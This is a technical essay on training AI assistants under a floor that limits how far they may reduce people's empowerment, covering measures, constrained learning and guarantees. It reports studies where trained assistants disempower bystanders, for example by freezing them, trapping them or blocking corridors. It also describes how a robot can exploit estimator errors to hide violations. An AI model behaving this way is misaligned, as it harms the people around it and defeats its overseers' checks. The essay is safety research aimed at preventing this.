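# Keeping an AI assistant above a human-empowerment floor while it is still learning

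## What an empowerment floor is and why learning can break it

An empowerment floor is the minimum influence over what happens next in their surroundings that an AI assistant must leave people. Researchers call this influence empowerment and measure it in bits. The assistant may do its job, such as cleaning a house, in any way that keeps people's empowerment at or above the floor.

Developers usually train such an assistant rather than program its behaviour by hand, and during training it acts badly for a while. An assistant that respects the floor by the end of training may have broken the floor thousands of times before then. Those violations matter little in a simulator but a good deal in somebody's home.

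### Learning by trial and error

The assistant is trained with reinforcement learning. At each step it observes the state of the world (where it is, where the person is, which doors are open), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy through updates, which make an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected and less likely if it brought less. A policy is judged by its total reward over time, so a good one may accept less reward now to get more later.

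The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses one to describe an assistant working beside a person. It has a set of states, a set of actions for the assistant, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant does not know how the person makes decisions, so the model includes her behaviour in the transition function, as part of the environment. The transition function is also unknown at the start, so the assistant learns what its actions do by taking them.

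An assistant that always repeated its best action so far would never learn about the actions it had not tried. Training methods therefore make it try other actions now and then, often at random. This is called exploration, and it is one of the two ways learning can break a floor.

### A person's control, in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because owning it leaves more things they could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this into a formula in 2005. For a person in state $s$, whose actions $A$ lead to a later state $S'$, empowerment is

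$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information $I$ is how much learning the person's action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. It is zero if the person's actions make no difference. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the person could bring about, regardless of what she is inclined to do. $A$ can be a single action or a sequence of actions, and the length of the sequence is the horizon.

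Salge and colleagues show that when each action leads to one certain outcome, the best spread of actions makes all reachable outcomes equally likely, so empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of those outcomes.

Take a household robot and a person who can reach 8 places in her home within the horizon. Her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The robot, in the course of some chore, parks in the corridor and stays there. She can now reach 2 places, which is 1 bit. Suppose the floor is 2 bits, or four places. The shortfall is the number of bits by which she lies below it:

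$$\max(0,\; 2 - 1) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

In this section every step with a shortfall above zero counts as one violation.

Her empowerment in this example depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is computed. If the horizon is so short that she could not have got past the corridor anyway, the parked robot does not reduce her empowerment. If it is long enough for the robot to finish and drive off, she can again reach all 8 places. So "2 bits" means little unless the number of steps is also fixed. Her empowerment also depends on the robot's policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by averaging over the robot's actions when computing the human's empowerment. A robot that stands in the corridor but moves aside when she approaches leaves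 her at or near 3 bits. An update to the robot's policy can therefore change her empowerment before either of them has moved.

Computing the maximum is hard outside small grids. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replace it with what they call effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information measured under the way the person and the robot actually behave. They do this because a learner has samples only of current behaviour.

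The two numbers can differ widely. If the person in the example goes to the kitchen half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven places, her effective empowerment is about 2.4 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, it is zero, even with every door open and the robot switched off. In that case, every step of her day would violate a 2-bit floor on effective empowerment.

Neither version considers how much the reachable places matter to her. A robot that leaves four cupboards accessible and blocks the bathroom has met a 2-bit floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose to give a person wide influence over things irrelevant to all her goals, rather than make every one of those goals attainable. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead, and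 score how likely the person would be to reach each of many possible goals if she pursued it. With $k$ goals that she can attain for certain, their measure is also $\log_2 k$, so if the goals are the eight places, it gives the same 3 bits. The measures differ once some places matter to her and others do not.

### Raising empowerment and keeping it above a floor

Most work on human empowerment has treated it as something to increase. Du and colleagues add it to the reward:

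$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}},$$

where $c_{\text{emp}}$ is a weight the designer chooses. They tested this on a simulated person in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides. With the empowerment assistant the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal also reached 100% when it had a short list of candidates with the right one on it, and took fewer steps, but it fell to between 50% and 55% when the list was too long or lacked the true goal. So raising empowerment is a reasonable way to help someone whose aims are unknown.

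However, adding empowerment to the reward with a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ does not give a floor, because the robot can still trade the person's empowerment for task reward. Parking in the corridor takes 2 bits from the person, so with a weight of 1 the robot gains by parking there whenever doing so brings more than 2 extra units of task reward per step. A larger weight raises this threshold but never forbids parking there. It also rewards a robot that already leaves the person with 3 bits for finding her a fourth when it should be cleaning. Under a floor of 2 bits, the robot may take her from 3 bits to 2 if the chore requires it, but it may not go lower for any amount of task reward.

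Enforcing the floor with a very large penalty calls for caution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) notes, in its discussion of earlier work, that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce degenerate behaviour, such as an agent that never moves. A cleaning robot that never leaves its charger would stay above the floor, unless the charger blocks the corridor, but it would not clean anything.

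The closest formal relative of the floor is in Catenacci Volpi and Polani's *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, where an agent maximises its own empowerment while keeping its expected task value above a minimum. The floor there applies to the task, and the empowerment belongs to the machine. The agent also plans with a known model of the world and does not learn, so the paper does not address what happens before an agent has learned its constraint.

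For a learner, the standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the MDP a cost $c$, which counts harm at each step, and a cost limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over everything that can happen when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The natural cost for the floor is the shortfall. Without discounting, a robot that blocks the corridor for five steps accumulates a cost of 5.

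Because the constraint applies to an average, a limit of 5 per day allows a robot to block the corridor for five steps every day, or for a hundred steps on one day in twenty. A limit of zero rules out both, because the number of blocked steps can't be negative and so can average zero only if the robot practically never blocks the corridor. But even then, the formula constrains only the policy $\pi$ that solves the problem, not the policies that came before it in training.

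### Why the learner may have to try it

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, point out that if the designer already knows the rewards and how the world responds to every action, a linear program can find the best policy under constraints of this averaged kind, without any trials. Trials become risky when the robot does not know which actions disempower people. Their method assumes no prior model, and they accept that unsafe events during training are then unavoidable, though they can bound them.

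In the simplest setting, a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options, some of which cause damage with a certain probability. It strikes off an option the first time that option causes damage, so it never strikes off a safe option and eventually finds all the unsafe ones. The expected number of times it chooses an unsafe option is at most the sum of $1/\mu$ over those options, where $\mu$ is each one's probability of damage. Unsafe options that rarely cause damage add the most to this bound, because the learner goes back to them many times before anything goes wrong.

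Suppose the household robot has 20 possible parking spots, 4 of them block the person's way, and she bumps into the robot on one in twenty stays in those 4. The bound is then an average of 80 stays in the bad spots. If the robot picks at random among the spots still on its list, the corresponding bound for finding all four is about 600 stays in total. She runs into the robot only four times, but she is below the floor during all 80 stays in the bad spots, even when she is asleep, because empowerment concerns what she could do. A robot that could measure her empowerment directly (a problem in its own right) would need only one stay in each bad spot. It would still violate the floor four times unless it could work out the effect of parking in a spot before parking there.

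The problem gets worse if the designer tolerates a small rate of damage, because the learner can no longer rule out an option after the first damaging event. It has to see several before it can be confident that the rate is too high. Delayed harm also makes the problem worse, as when the robot leaves a crate in the corridor at night and the person finds it in the morning. Castellano and colleagues show that longer delays are associated with more exposure.

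*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the ["notorious paradox"] of learning a safe policy without data or a prior model of the dangerous region. In the paper's comparison, standard model-free methods with a cost limit of zero still violated constraints after training had converged.

The heading above uses "may" because a designer usually knows something before the robot starts learning. A rule against stopping in doorways has no drawback and spares the person most of the 80 stays. A floor plan, a cautious starting policy, or a simulated person to practise on also gives the robot knowledge before it meets anyone. The best evidence on how much such knowledge covers comes from assistants that had finished training.

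Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated person in a 5×5 grid while a second simulated person, the bystander, went about her own business. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and its objective, the trained assistant left the bystander worse off in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The ways it did so varied a great deal:

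- An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up parked on the bystander's goal.
- One that could do both built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it, which is close to the corridor example, though this did not happen in every training run.
- One that could move boxes from a distance left the bystander shut in a corner, because freeing her never helped the user.
- One with the power to freeze the bystander used it whenever she moved near the user.

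A designer who listed forbidden acts in advance would probably have included the last one and missed at least one of the others.

These results also show the other way learning can break a floor, which is through the updates themselves. The random assistant behaves roughly like a learner that has not yet been trained, and it left the bystander with more control than the trained one did. The harm came from the policy getting better at earning a reward that did not account for the bystander, so less exploration would not have prevented it.

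### What anyone has trained so far

A short search of research preprints, but not of the wider web or the news, found no published case of anyone training an assistant under a human-empowerment floor. One may exist. The available evidence comes from two related kinds of work, each of which covers half of the problem.

Research on assistants has used empowerment as an objective but not as a constraint. Myers and colleagues trained assistants to raise effective empowerment in a grid of obstacles and in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and Du and colleagues tried a rough substitute for empowerment with real users steering a simulated lunar lander. Yang and colleagues come closest to protecting someone, in a preliminary test where the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander,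 this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, while significantly reducing the user's reward. The joint objective rewards the assistant for raising the bystander's empowerment but doesn't guarantee a minimum level.

Research on constrained robot learning sets limits on costs and counts how often robots violate them during training, which a person living with the robot would want to know. These costs are mostly events such as collisions, which are visible at the step where they happen. A person loses empowerment when they can no longer do things they could have done before, and a robot can cause this without any physical contact. Violation counts from that field are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often a robot would breach an empowerment floor during training.

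## Writing the floor as a cost the assistant can be trained on

Constrained learning methods keep a cost below a limit, but an empowerment floor keeps a quantity above a minimum, so the designer has to turn the floor into a cost. To do this, the designer must decide how to average the cost, whose control the floor protects and how to measure that control. A robot that passes under one set of choices can fail under another.

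### From "at least" to "at most"

The natural cost is the shortfall. If $E(s)$ is a person's empowerment in state $s$ and $F$ is the floor, then

$$c(s) = \max(0,\; F - E(s)).$$

In the corridor example, the floor is 2 bits, so the cost is $\max(0, 2-3) = 0$ while the corridor is open and $\max(0, 2-1) = 1$ at every step while the robot blocks it. As before, each blocked step counts as one violation.

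The maximum stops the robot from using steps above the floor to offset later steps below it. Suppose the robot leaves the corridor open for five steps and then blocks it for five. Without the maximum, the costs would be −1 five times and +1 five times, which add up to zero. With the maximum, each −1 becomes 0, so the total is 5.

A designer could also count the steps below the floor, or square the shortfall. These can rank two robots quite differently:

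| What the robot does in a day | Steps below the floor | Total shortfall | Total squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person at 1.9 bits for 100 steps | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Leaves her at 0 bits for 5 steps | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Most people would probably mind the second day more, since for five steps nothing she did made any difference. The plain shortfall is the same for both days, and the step count makes the first look twenty times worse. Squaring the shortfall correctly ranks the second day as worse but gives totals that are hard to interpret. Adding a second cost with a lower floor, say half a bit, and a much stricter limit also treats the second day as worse, and its totals are still in bits.

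Discounting can also hide violations that happen late in a session. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps into the session has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. A robot could shut the person in every evening and use little of its cost limit. For a floor, it is safer to add up costs without discounting over a session of fixed length.

### Average, situation or probability

Most constrained methods limit an expected total, which is an average over sessions. The designer may be tempted to average over the people in a shared home as well. Suppose three people have 3 bits of empowerment each and a fourth, shut in her room, has 0. Their average is 2.25 bits, so the household passes a 2-bit floor.

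Averaging the shortfalls is better, because the other three people's spare control no longer offsets her shortfall. But the average shortfall is only 0.5 bits per step, so any limit of 0.5 or more lets the robot keep her shut in permanently.

The alternative is to require $E(s) \ge F$ in every state the robot reaches. Catenacci Volpi and Polani faced the same choice in their reversed problem, where the floor applies to task value. They set a separate threshold for each state because a single global average would not specify how much task value the agent must secure in any particular state.

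A home needs separate thresholds for a more practical reason. Someone in a small bathroom may have only 1 bit of empowerment within the horizon even with the robot unplugged, so no policy can give her 2, and the bathroom's threshold has to be lower than the hall's. Heitzig and Potham mention forbidding any fall in long-term human power, but warn that this may leave the robot with no permissible policy.

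A probability constraint limits the chance that a violation happens at all:

$$\Pr\big(E(s_t) < F \text{ at some step } t \text{ of the session}\big) \le \delta.$$

Methods that handle only expected costs can still limit the probability of any violation during a session. The designer charges a cost of 1 for the first violation and nothing for later ones, so the expected total cost equals that probability. The state must then record whether a violation has already happened.

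The strictness of $\delta$ depends heavily on whether it applies to each step or each session. A limit of 1% per step allows an average of ten violations in a session of 1,000 steps. If violations were independent, only about one such session in 23,000 would have none. A limit of 1% per session is far stricter, but it doesn't limit severity, so the robot may confine someone for a whole session as long as this happens in no more than one session in a hundred. A probability limit therefore works best alongside a limit on the shortfall.

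### Whose empowerment counts

An assistant usually has one user, and it is easy to write the floor for that user alone. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, the set of small simulated worlds described in the last section, to find out how doing so affects everyone else.

The user and the bystander walk to their goals by a fixed path-planning rule, and a new goal appears whenever one of them reaches hers. The assistant learns over 1.25 million steps. Its reward is either the user's empowerment or a score for helping with the goal it infers she has.

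The reference for comparison, as before, is an assistant that acts at random. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over a session with an assistant that follows policy $\pi$. Bystander disempowerment is then

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

and the trained assistant $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. These are the shares of layouts where that happened, out of 100 for each type of assistant:

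| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both ends of the 27–96% range come from the most capable assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing her. With the other reward, which already assumes that the bystander moves at random, the assistant gains less by stopping her. The choice of reward made no significant difference for the two assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it.

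A designer therefore can't tell from the floor plan alone whether bystanders are safe. Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which they are not. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$ bits. If the trained assistant chooses such actions $\eta$ more times than the reference (a discounted count), and everything else it does gives back at most $\epsilon$ bits, the bystander loses at least $\eta\delta_B - \epsilon$ bits. With four extra trade-offs of half a bit each and 1 bit given back, the bystander loses at least 1 bit over the session. The proof is close to bookkeeping, but it shows that a designer should monitor how often the assistant helps its user at someone else's expense.

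The percentages cannot be read as rates of floor breaches, because the definition counts a tiny loss the same as confinement. And because $D_B$ compares totals, a bystander who gains control in the morning and loses it in the afternoon may not count at all. The generator also starts the user where boxes can trap her, which gives the assistant a reason to rearrange things, and there may be fewer such reasons in homes.

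Whether an assistant counts as disempowering someone also depends on the reference it is compared with. The bystander whom one assistant left in a corner had started out trapped there. Leaving her counts as disempowerment when the reference is a random assistant, which moves boxes about and sometimes frees her by accident, but it would not if the reference were a robot that is switched off.

An absolute floor raises the same problem, because the trapped bystander is below it before the robot has moved. If the floor is only meant to cover what the robot causes, the cost for person $h$ at step $t$ can be

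$$c_h(s_t) = \max\big(0,\; \min(F,\, E^{\text{off}}_{h,t}) - E_h(s_t)\big),$$

where $E^{\text{off}}_{h,t}$ is her empowerment at the same step of a simulated session in which the robot never acted. It isn't enough to imagine switching the robot off now. If it left a crate in the corridor an hour ago, she would be just as stuck with the robot off, and the cost would wrongly come out as zero.

The safest way to protect several people is to give each of them a separate cost and limit. Treating them as one combined person is risky because the total can stay above the floor while one of them loses all empowerment. Two people with 3 independent bits each have 6 bits together, and shutting one of them in still leaves 3, which is above a 2-bit floor. Myers and colleagues note that their single "human" can stand for everyone other than the robot, which is reasonable when the aim is to raise empowerment.

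If the designer wants one number for a whole household, Heitzig and Potham offer a better one. With $I_h(s)$ as the power of person $h$ in bits, they define

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi > 0$ gives more weight to the people with the least power. For the four residents above, with $\xi = 1$, $P$ is about −0.46 bits, so the household clearly fails. Keeping $P$ at or above $\xi F$ also guarantees every person at least $F$ bits, because no single term can exceed the whole sum.

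However, the constraint tightens as more people arrive. Four people with equal power need 4 bits each to satisfy a 2-bit floor on $P$ when $\xi = 1$. At $\xi = 4$, the corresponding floor of $P \ge 8$ requires 2.5 bits each.

### Choosing a measure and an estimator

Exact empowerment is hard to compute outside small grids, so the robot has to use an estimate, and the common estimates measure rather different things.

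The simplest method is to sample possible futures and count the distinct states they end in. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories from each state and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states of the person and the blocks. This works when the world is predictable, but otherwise the count also includes differences due to chance, which the person doesn't control. For example, a cat that might wander into any of four rooms could add 2 bits to the count, whatever the person did.

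The estimator in Disempower-Grid avoids this. It tries each of the person's possible first moves, simulates the next steps many times, and computes how much the first move reveals about where she is after three steps. Because only the first move counts, someone with five possible moves can score at most $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits, even in an empty room, and the random moves that follow lower the score further. A 2-bit floor that suits the corridor example would be nearly impossible to meet on this measure.

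Sampling was too slow for Du and colleagues' experiment with real users, so they replaced the count with the variance of the end positions from ten sampled trajectories. Variance isn't measured in bits and can rank situations in the wrong order. Two reachable spots 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres but give the person only 1 bit of empowerment, while eight spots spaced a metre apart have a variance of 5.25 square metres and give the person 3 bits.

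Du and colleagues report that the inaccurate measure occasionally led the grid assistant to block the person's goal, though the person still reached it in at least 99 of 100 trials. The lunar lander experiment reveals a more serious problem for a floor. The pilot and the assistant steered the same craft, so the variance measured how controllable the craft was, whoever was controlling it. When the researchers weighted this term too heavily, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover. A floor on that measure would not protect the pilot's own influence.

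Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment from experience, without simulating futures. They train one network to represent the current state together with the person's and the robot's actions, a second to represent the state with only the robot's action, and a third to represent a later state. Training gives a high score to pairs of present and future that really occurred together and a low score to mismatched pairs. The difference between the scores with and without the person's action approximates

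$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)} + \text{constant},$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ the later state. Averaged over experience, the first term is the mutual information that the floor needs.

The constant is harmless when the robot only tries to raise empowerment, because adding the same amount to every option does not change which is best. It matters for a floor, because a constant of 0.4 bits makes a person with 1.6 bits appear to have 2. The designer could measure the offset in a sealed room, where the true value is zero, and subtract it, but this may not be enough. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapts the method to measure how much influence AI agents have over text games and websites, and its derivation leaves an error that can vary with the situation and the action.

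Their results also show how small effective empowerment can be when it covers only one action at a time. In a 4×4 grid, the agents averaged 0.19 bits when allowed to reason before acting and 0.01 bits otherwise. A figure like 2 bits, which comes from counting reachable rooms, doesn't carry over to this measure, so its floor has to be based on measurements taken in situations that people find acceptable.

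Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure can leave out places that don't matter to anyone. For a person $h$ and a possible goal $g$, which is a set of states she might want to reach, her capability is 1 if she is already there. Otherwise it is

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, a number below 1, discounts goals that take longer. The capability is zero if the episode ends before she gets there. Her power adds up all her possible goals:

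$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, so a reliable option counts for more than several doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

Suppose the robot in the corridor moves aside only half the times she wants to pass. If we ignore the discount, she can reach two places for certain and six with probability one half. With $\zeta = 2$ her power is $\log_2(2 + 6 \times 0.25)$, about 1.8 bits, which is below the floor. With $\zeta = 1.2$ it is about 2.2 bits, which is above the floor. The discount also lowers her power. If all eight places are open but ten steps away, then with $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 2$ she has about 2.7 bits, compared with 3 without the discount. Anyone who writes a floor in these units also has to fix $\zeta$ and $\gamma_h$.

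In principle, this measure suits a floor best because it accounts for how people actually behave and which goals they might have, but it is also the hardest to compute. Heitzig and Potham assume a complete model of the world and leave methods for large worlds to later work.

Each of these estimates depends on assumptions or data about how people act. The sampling methods assume that a person can make any available move, or that she moves at random. Heitzig and Potham's method needs a model of what she would do for each goal she might have. The method of Myers and colleagues needs no explicit model, but the robot must observe her actions, and its training data must come from her or from something that behaves like her. Errors in these assumptions or data lead to errors in the cost, as discussed in a later section.

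### A cost that changes with every update

Effective empowerment depends on how the assistant behaves, and so does Heitzig and Potham's measure. The cost is therefore really

$$c_\pi(s) = \max(0,\; F - E(s;\pi)),$$

with the assistant's own policy $\pi$ inside it. If an update turns a robot that steps aside in the corridor into one that stays put, the cost rises from 0 to 1 before the robot has done anything differently.

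The standard constrained Markov decision process does not allow for this, because its cost is a fixed function of state and action. The proofs behind trust-region methods rely on that. Costs that the robot recorded last week reflect last week's policy, and so does any network trained on them to predict future costs. Heitzig and Potham recognise a related problem in their own proposal and connect it to performative reinforcement learning, which studies tasks where the policy in use changes the rewards.

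The simplest remedy is to compute the cost as if some fixed assistant were present. The published estimator for Disempower-Grid works roughly this way. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment under the trained assistant's policy, but their sampling procedure moves everyone else at random, apparently including the assistant. The result depends only on the layout, so it doesn't change between updates and standard methods apply. But it misses harm from the assistant's future behavior, so an assistant that always blocks the doorway when someone approaches gets the same score as one that wanders off.

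Otherwise the designer has to re-estimate the cost after each update, using new samples from the new policy. Myers and colleagues update their networks throughout training, but on experience stored in a buffer, some of which may come from earlier policies, so the estimate can lag behind the robot's current policy.

Keeping policy updates small gives only a weak guarantee that the person's empowerment will stay near its old value. Suppose the old and new policies choose different actions with a probability of at most 1% at each step, and the horizon is three steps. The robot then behaves identically under both policies at least 97% of the time, but a standard entropy inequality limits the change in the person's empowerment over eight places only to about 0.55 bits. Most updates would change it far less, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the worst case or measure empowerment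 again.

Yang and colleagues keep their simulated people's behaviour fixed, but acknowledge that real people may adapt to repeated disempowerment. A resident who stops trying to use the corridor because the robot keeps blocking it has less effective empowerment than before, even on days when the robot leaves it clear.

### Errors that hide violations

Suppose the floor is 2 bits, the estimator reads 2.2, and the error may be as large as 0.4 in either direction. The true value is between 1.8 and 2.6, so the person may be up to 0.2 bits below the floor. The formula still gives a cost of 0 because the reading is above the floor, and the robot then gets no signal during training that anything is wrong.

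The usual protection is a safety margin $m$, which raises the level that the reading $\hat{E}$ has to reach:

$$c(s) = \max(0,\; F + m - \hat{E}(s)).$$

With a margin of 0.4, the reading must be at least 2.4. A reading of 2.2 now has a cost of 0.2, the largest shortfall consistent with that reading.

How much protection this gives depends on what "an error of 0.4" means. If errors never exceed 0.4, a reading of 2.4 guarantees that the person has at least 2 bits. If 0.4 is the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, a person just below 2 bits will still get a reading of 2.4 or more about 16% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires a margin of 0.66. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, but doesn't correct an estimator that always reads too high.

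Training also makes errors worse by steering the robot toward situations where the estimate is too high. Suppose ten parking spots each leave the person with 1.8 bits, and the estimator's error varies across spots with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits. The estimate for each spot has about a 7% chance of being 2.4 bits or more, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the ten is that high. A robot that gains reward by parking there will settle on that spot. The designer should therefore check the estimator in the situations the trained robot chooses, because a random sample will make it look more accurate than it is in use.

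The best measurements of such errors come from Song and colleagues, though for AI agents rather than people. In two text games where they could calculate the answer directly, their estimator's typical error was between 0.05 and 0.16 bits. This is large relative to the agents' empowerment, which was often only 0.2 or 0.3 bits. On a shopping site, estimates for failed login attempts averaged −0.094 bits, which is impossible because true mutual information cannot be negative. Underestimates like these only make a robot more cautious.

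The estimator also erred in the opposite direction, overstating empowerment. In a customer-service test, weaker agents made up invalid commands and got varied error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. For the same reason, a person could look well empowered if each of their light switches made a different beep but none turned on a light.

Readings are least reliable early in training, when the robot is also exploring most. Song and colleagues' estimates took about 10,000 training steps to settle, even though the agents they measured were not changing. Myers and colleagues start their networks and the robot's policy from random values at the same time, so the first readings barely reflect how much control anyone has. If those readings happen to be high, the robot can violate the floor at every step and record a cost of zero.

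A designer can avoid the worst of this by training the estimator on data from a safe starting policy before the robot learns anything. The estimate then describes people living with that policy, so the designer needs to check it again after the policy is updated. Situations with known answers, such as a sealed room and an open one, are convenient for testing the estimator. The margin can start wide and shrink as the errors on those tests fall.

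The margin can't be arbitrarily wide. The person in the corridor example never has more than 3 bits, so with a 2-bit floor and a margin of 1, the robot may not block any of her eight places, even for a moment. With a larger margin, even an accurate reading of 3 bits incurs a cost. A designer who cannot get the error below 1 bit would do better to protect particular routes and doors that a sensor can check directly, and accept that the list will leave something out.

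## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

Once the floor is written as a limit on a cost function, a designer can choose among training guarantees of very different strength. The weakest covers only the trained robot, and the strongest covers every step the robot takes near a person. Researchers use the phrase "zero violation" for several of these guarantees, so it is safer to go by the formula than the name.

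Training lasts $T$ sessions. In session $t$ the robot follows policy $\pi_t$, whose expected total cost over the session is $J_c(\pi_t)$. In this section a violation is the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit $d$, except where a guarantee concerns single steps. The theorems also cover regret, the total reward the robot gives up compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per session shrinks towards zero as training goes on, and a method without sublinear regret never properly learns its task.

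### The final policy complies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{final}}) \le d + \varepsilon$$

This guarantee allows anything to happen to a person before training ends. It is reasonable for a robot that trains in a simulator.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) proves this guarantee for a simple method. Before each update, the method estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is within the limit plus a small tolerance, it adds the policy to a list and then updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost. At the end, it picks one policy at random from the list.

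After $T$ updates, that policy's violation is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Xu and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound of order $T^{-1/4}$ for a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on the constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) along with the policy. Ignoring constants, reducing the violation to 0.01 takes 10,000 updates at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one. When the policy is a neural network, the faster bound also includes an error that more training does not remove. This error shrinks only as the network gets wider, and halving it takes roughly 256 times the width.

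The method can start from any policy, safe or not. But the bound excludes every policy that failed the cost check, even though a person living with the robot would have experienced those policies too.

The designer also has to ask which policy counts as final, because many theorems hold only for an average of the policies from training. Suppose the assistant may block the corridor for at most five steps a day, and the policies alternate between blocking it for ten steps and not blocking it at all. The average is five steps, which complies, but training may stop on a policy that blocks the corridor for ten.

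*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) gives a way around this for ordinary costs. The method averages how often the policies take each action in each state, and builds a single policy from those averages. It also trains against a slightly tighter limit, say 4.5 instead of 5, so that the final policy has zero violation despite the remaining learning error. This guarantee covers only the final policy, and the method assumes a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action.

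The averaging step can fail for empowerment, because an averaged policy can fall below a floor that every policy in the average meets. Suppose a person has two call buttons. Under one policy, the left button makes the robot open the front door and the right button makes it open the back door. Under another policy, the buttons are swapped. She has 1 bit of empowerment under either policy. If the robot follows one or the other at random without telling her which, she has 0 bits, because neither button predicts which door will open.

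A last-iterate guarantee, which applies to the last policy that training produced, is therefore the better choice for an empowerment floor. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue for such guarantees more generally, because people deploy a single policy. They extend them from problems with small tables of states to large problems with a known structure, though their experiment is synthetic.

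### The average over training complies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_t) - d\big) \le \varepsilon_T, \qquad \varepsilon_T \to 0$$

This formula does cover the policies used during training, but it lets good sessions pay for bad ones. Take a robot that keeps a person 1 bit below her floor for 100 sessions and then 0.2 bits above it for 900. If the sum counts distance from the floor with its sign, the total is

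$$100 \times 1 - 900 \times 0.2 = 100 - 180 = -80,$$

which passes easily. Yet she went through 100 bit-sessions of shortfall (one bit-session is one bit below the floor for one session). The sum is back to zero by session 600, and from then on it contains no sign that anything went wrong.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to letting later surpluses offset earlier shortfalls. Their example is a self-driving car, where avoiding a second crash does not undo the first. The same is true of control over one's home, since an extra fifth of a bit of empowerment in June does not make up for being unable to leave one's room in March.

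Using the shortfall as the cost stops cancellation within a session, as the previous section showed, but not between sessions. Suppose the limit is 0.2 bits per session. If the first 100 sessions have a shortfall of 1.2 bits and the other 900 have none, each bad session counts as +1 and each good one as −0.2, so the total is −80 again. A limit of zero would fix this, but most of the theorems in the rest of this section require a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and no policy has a shortfall below zero. A designer who wants those theorems needs a small positive limit and a sum in which good sessions do not offset bad ones.

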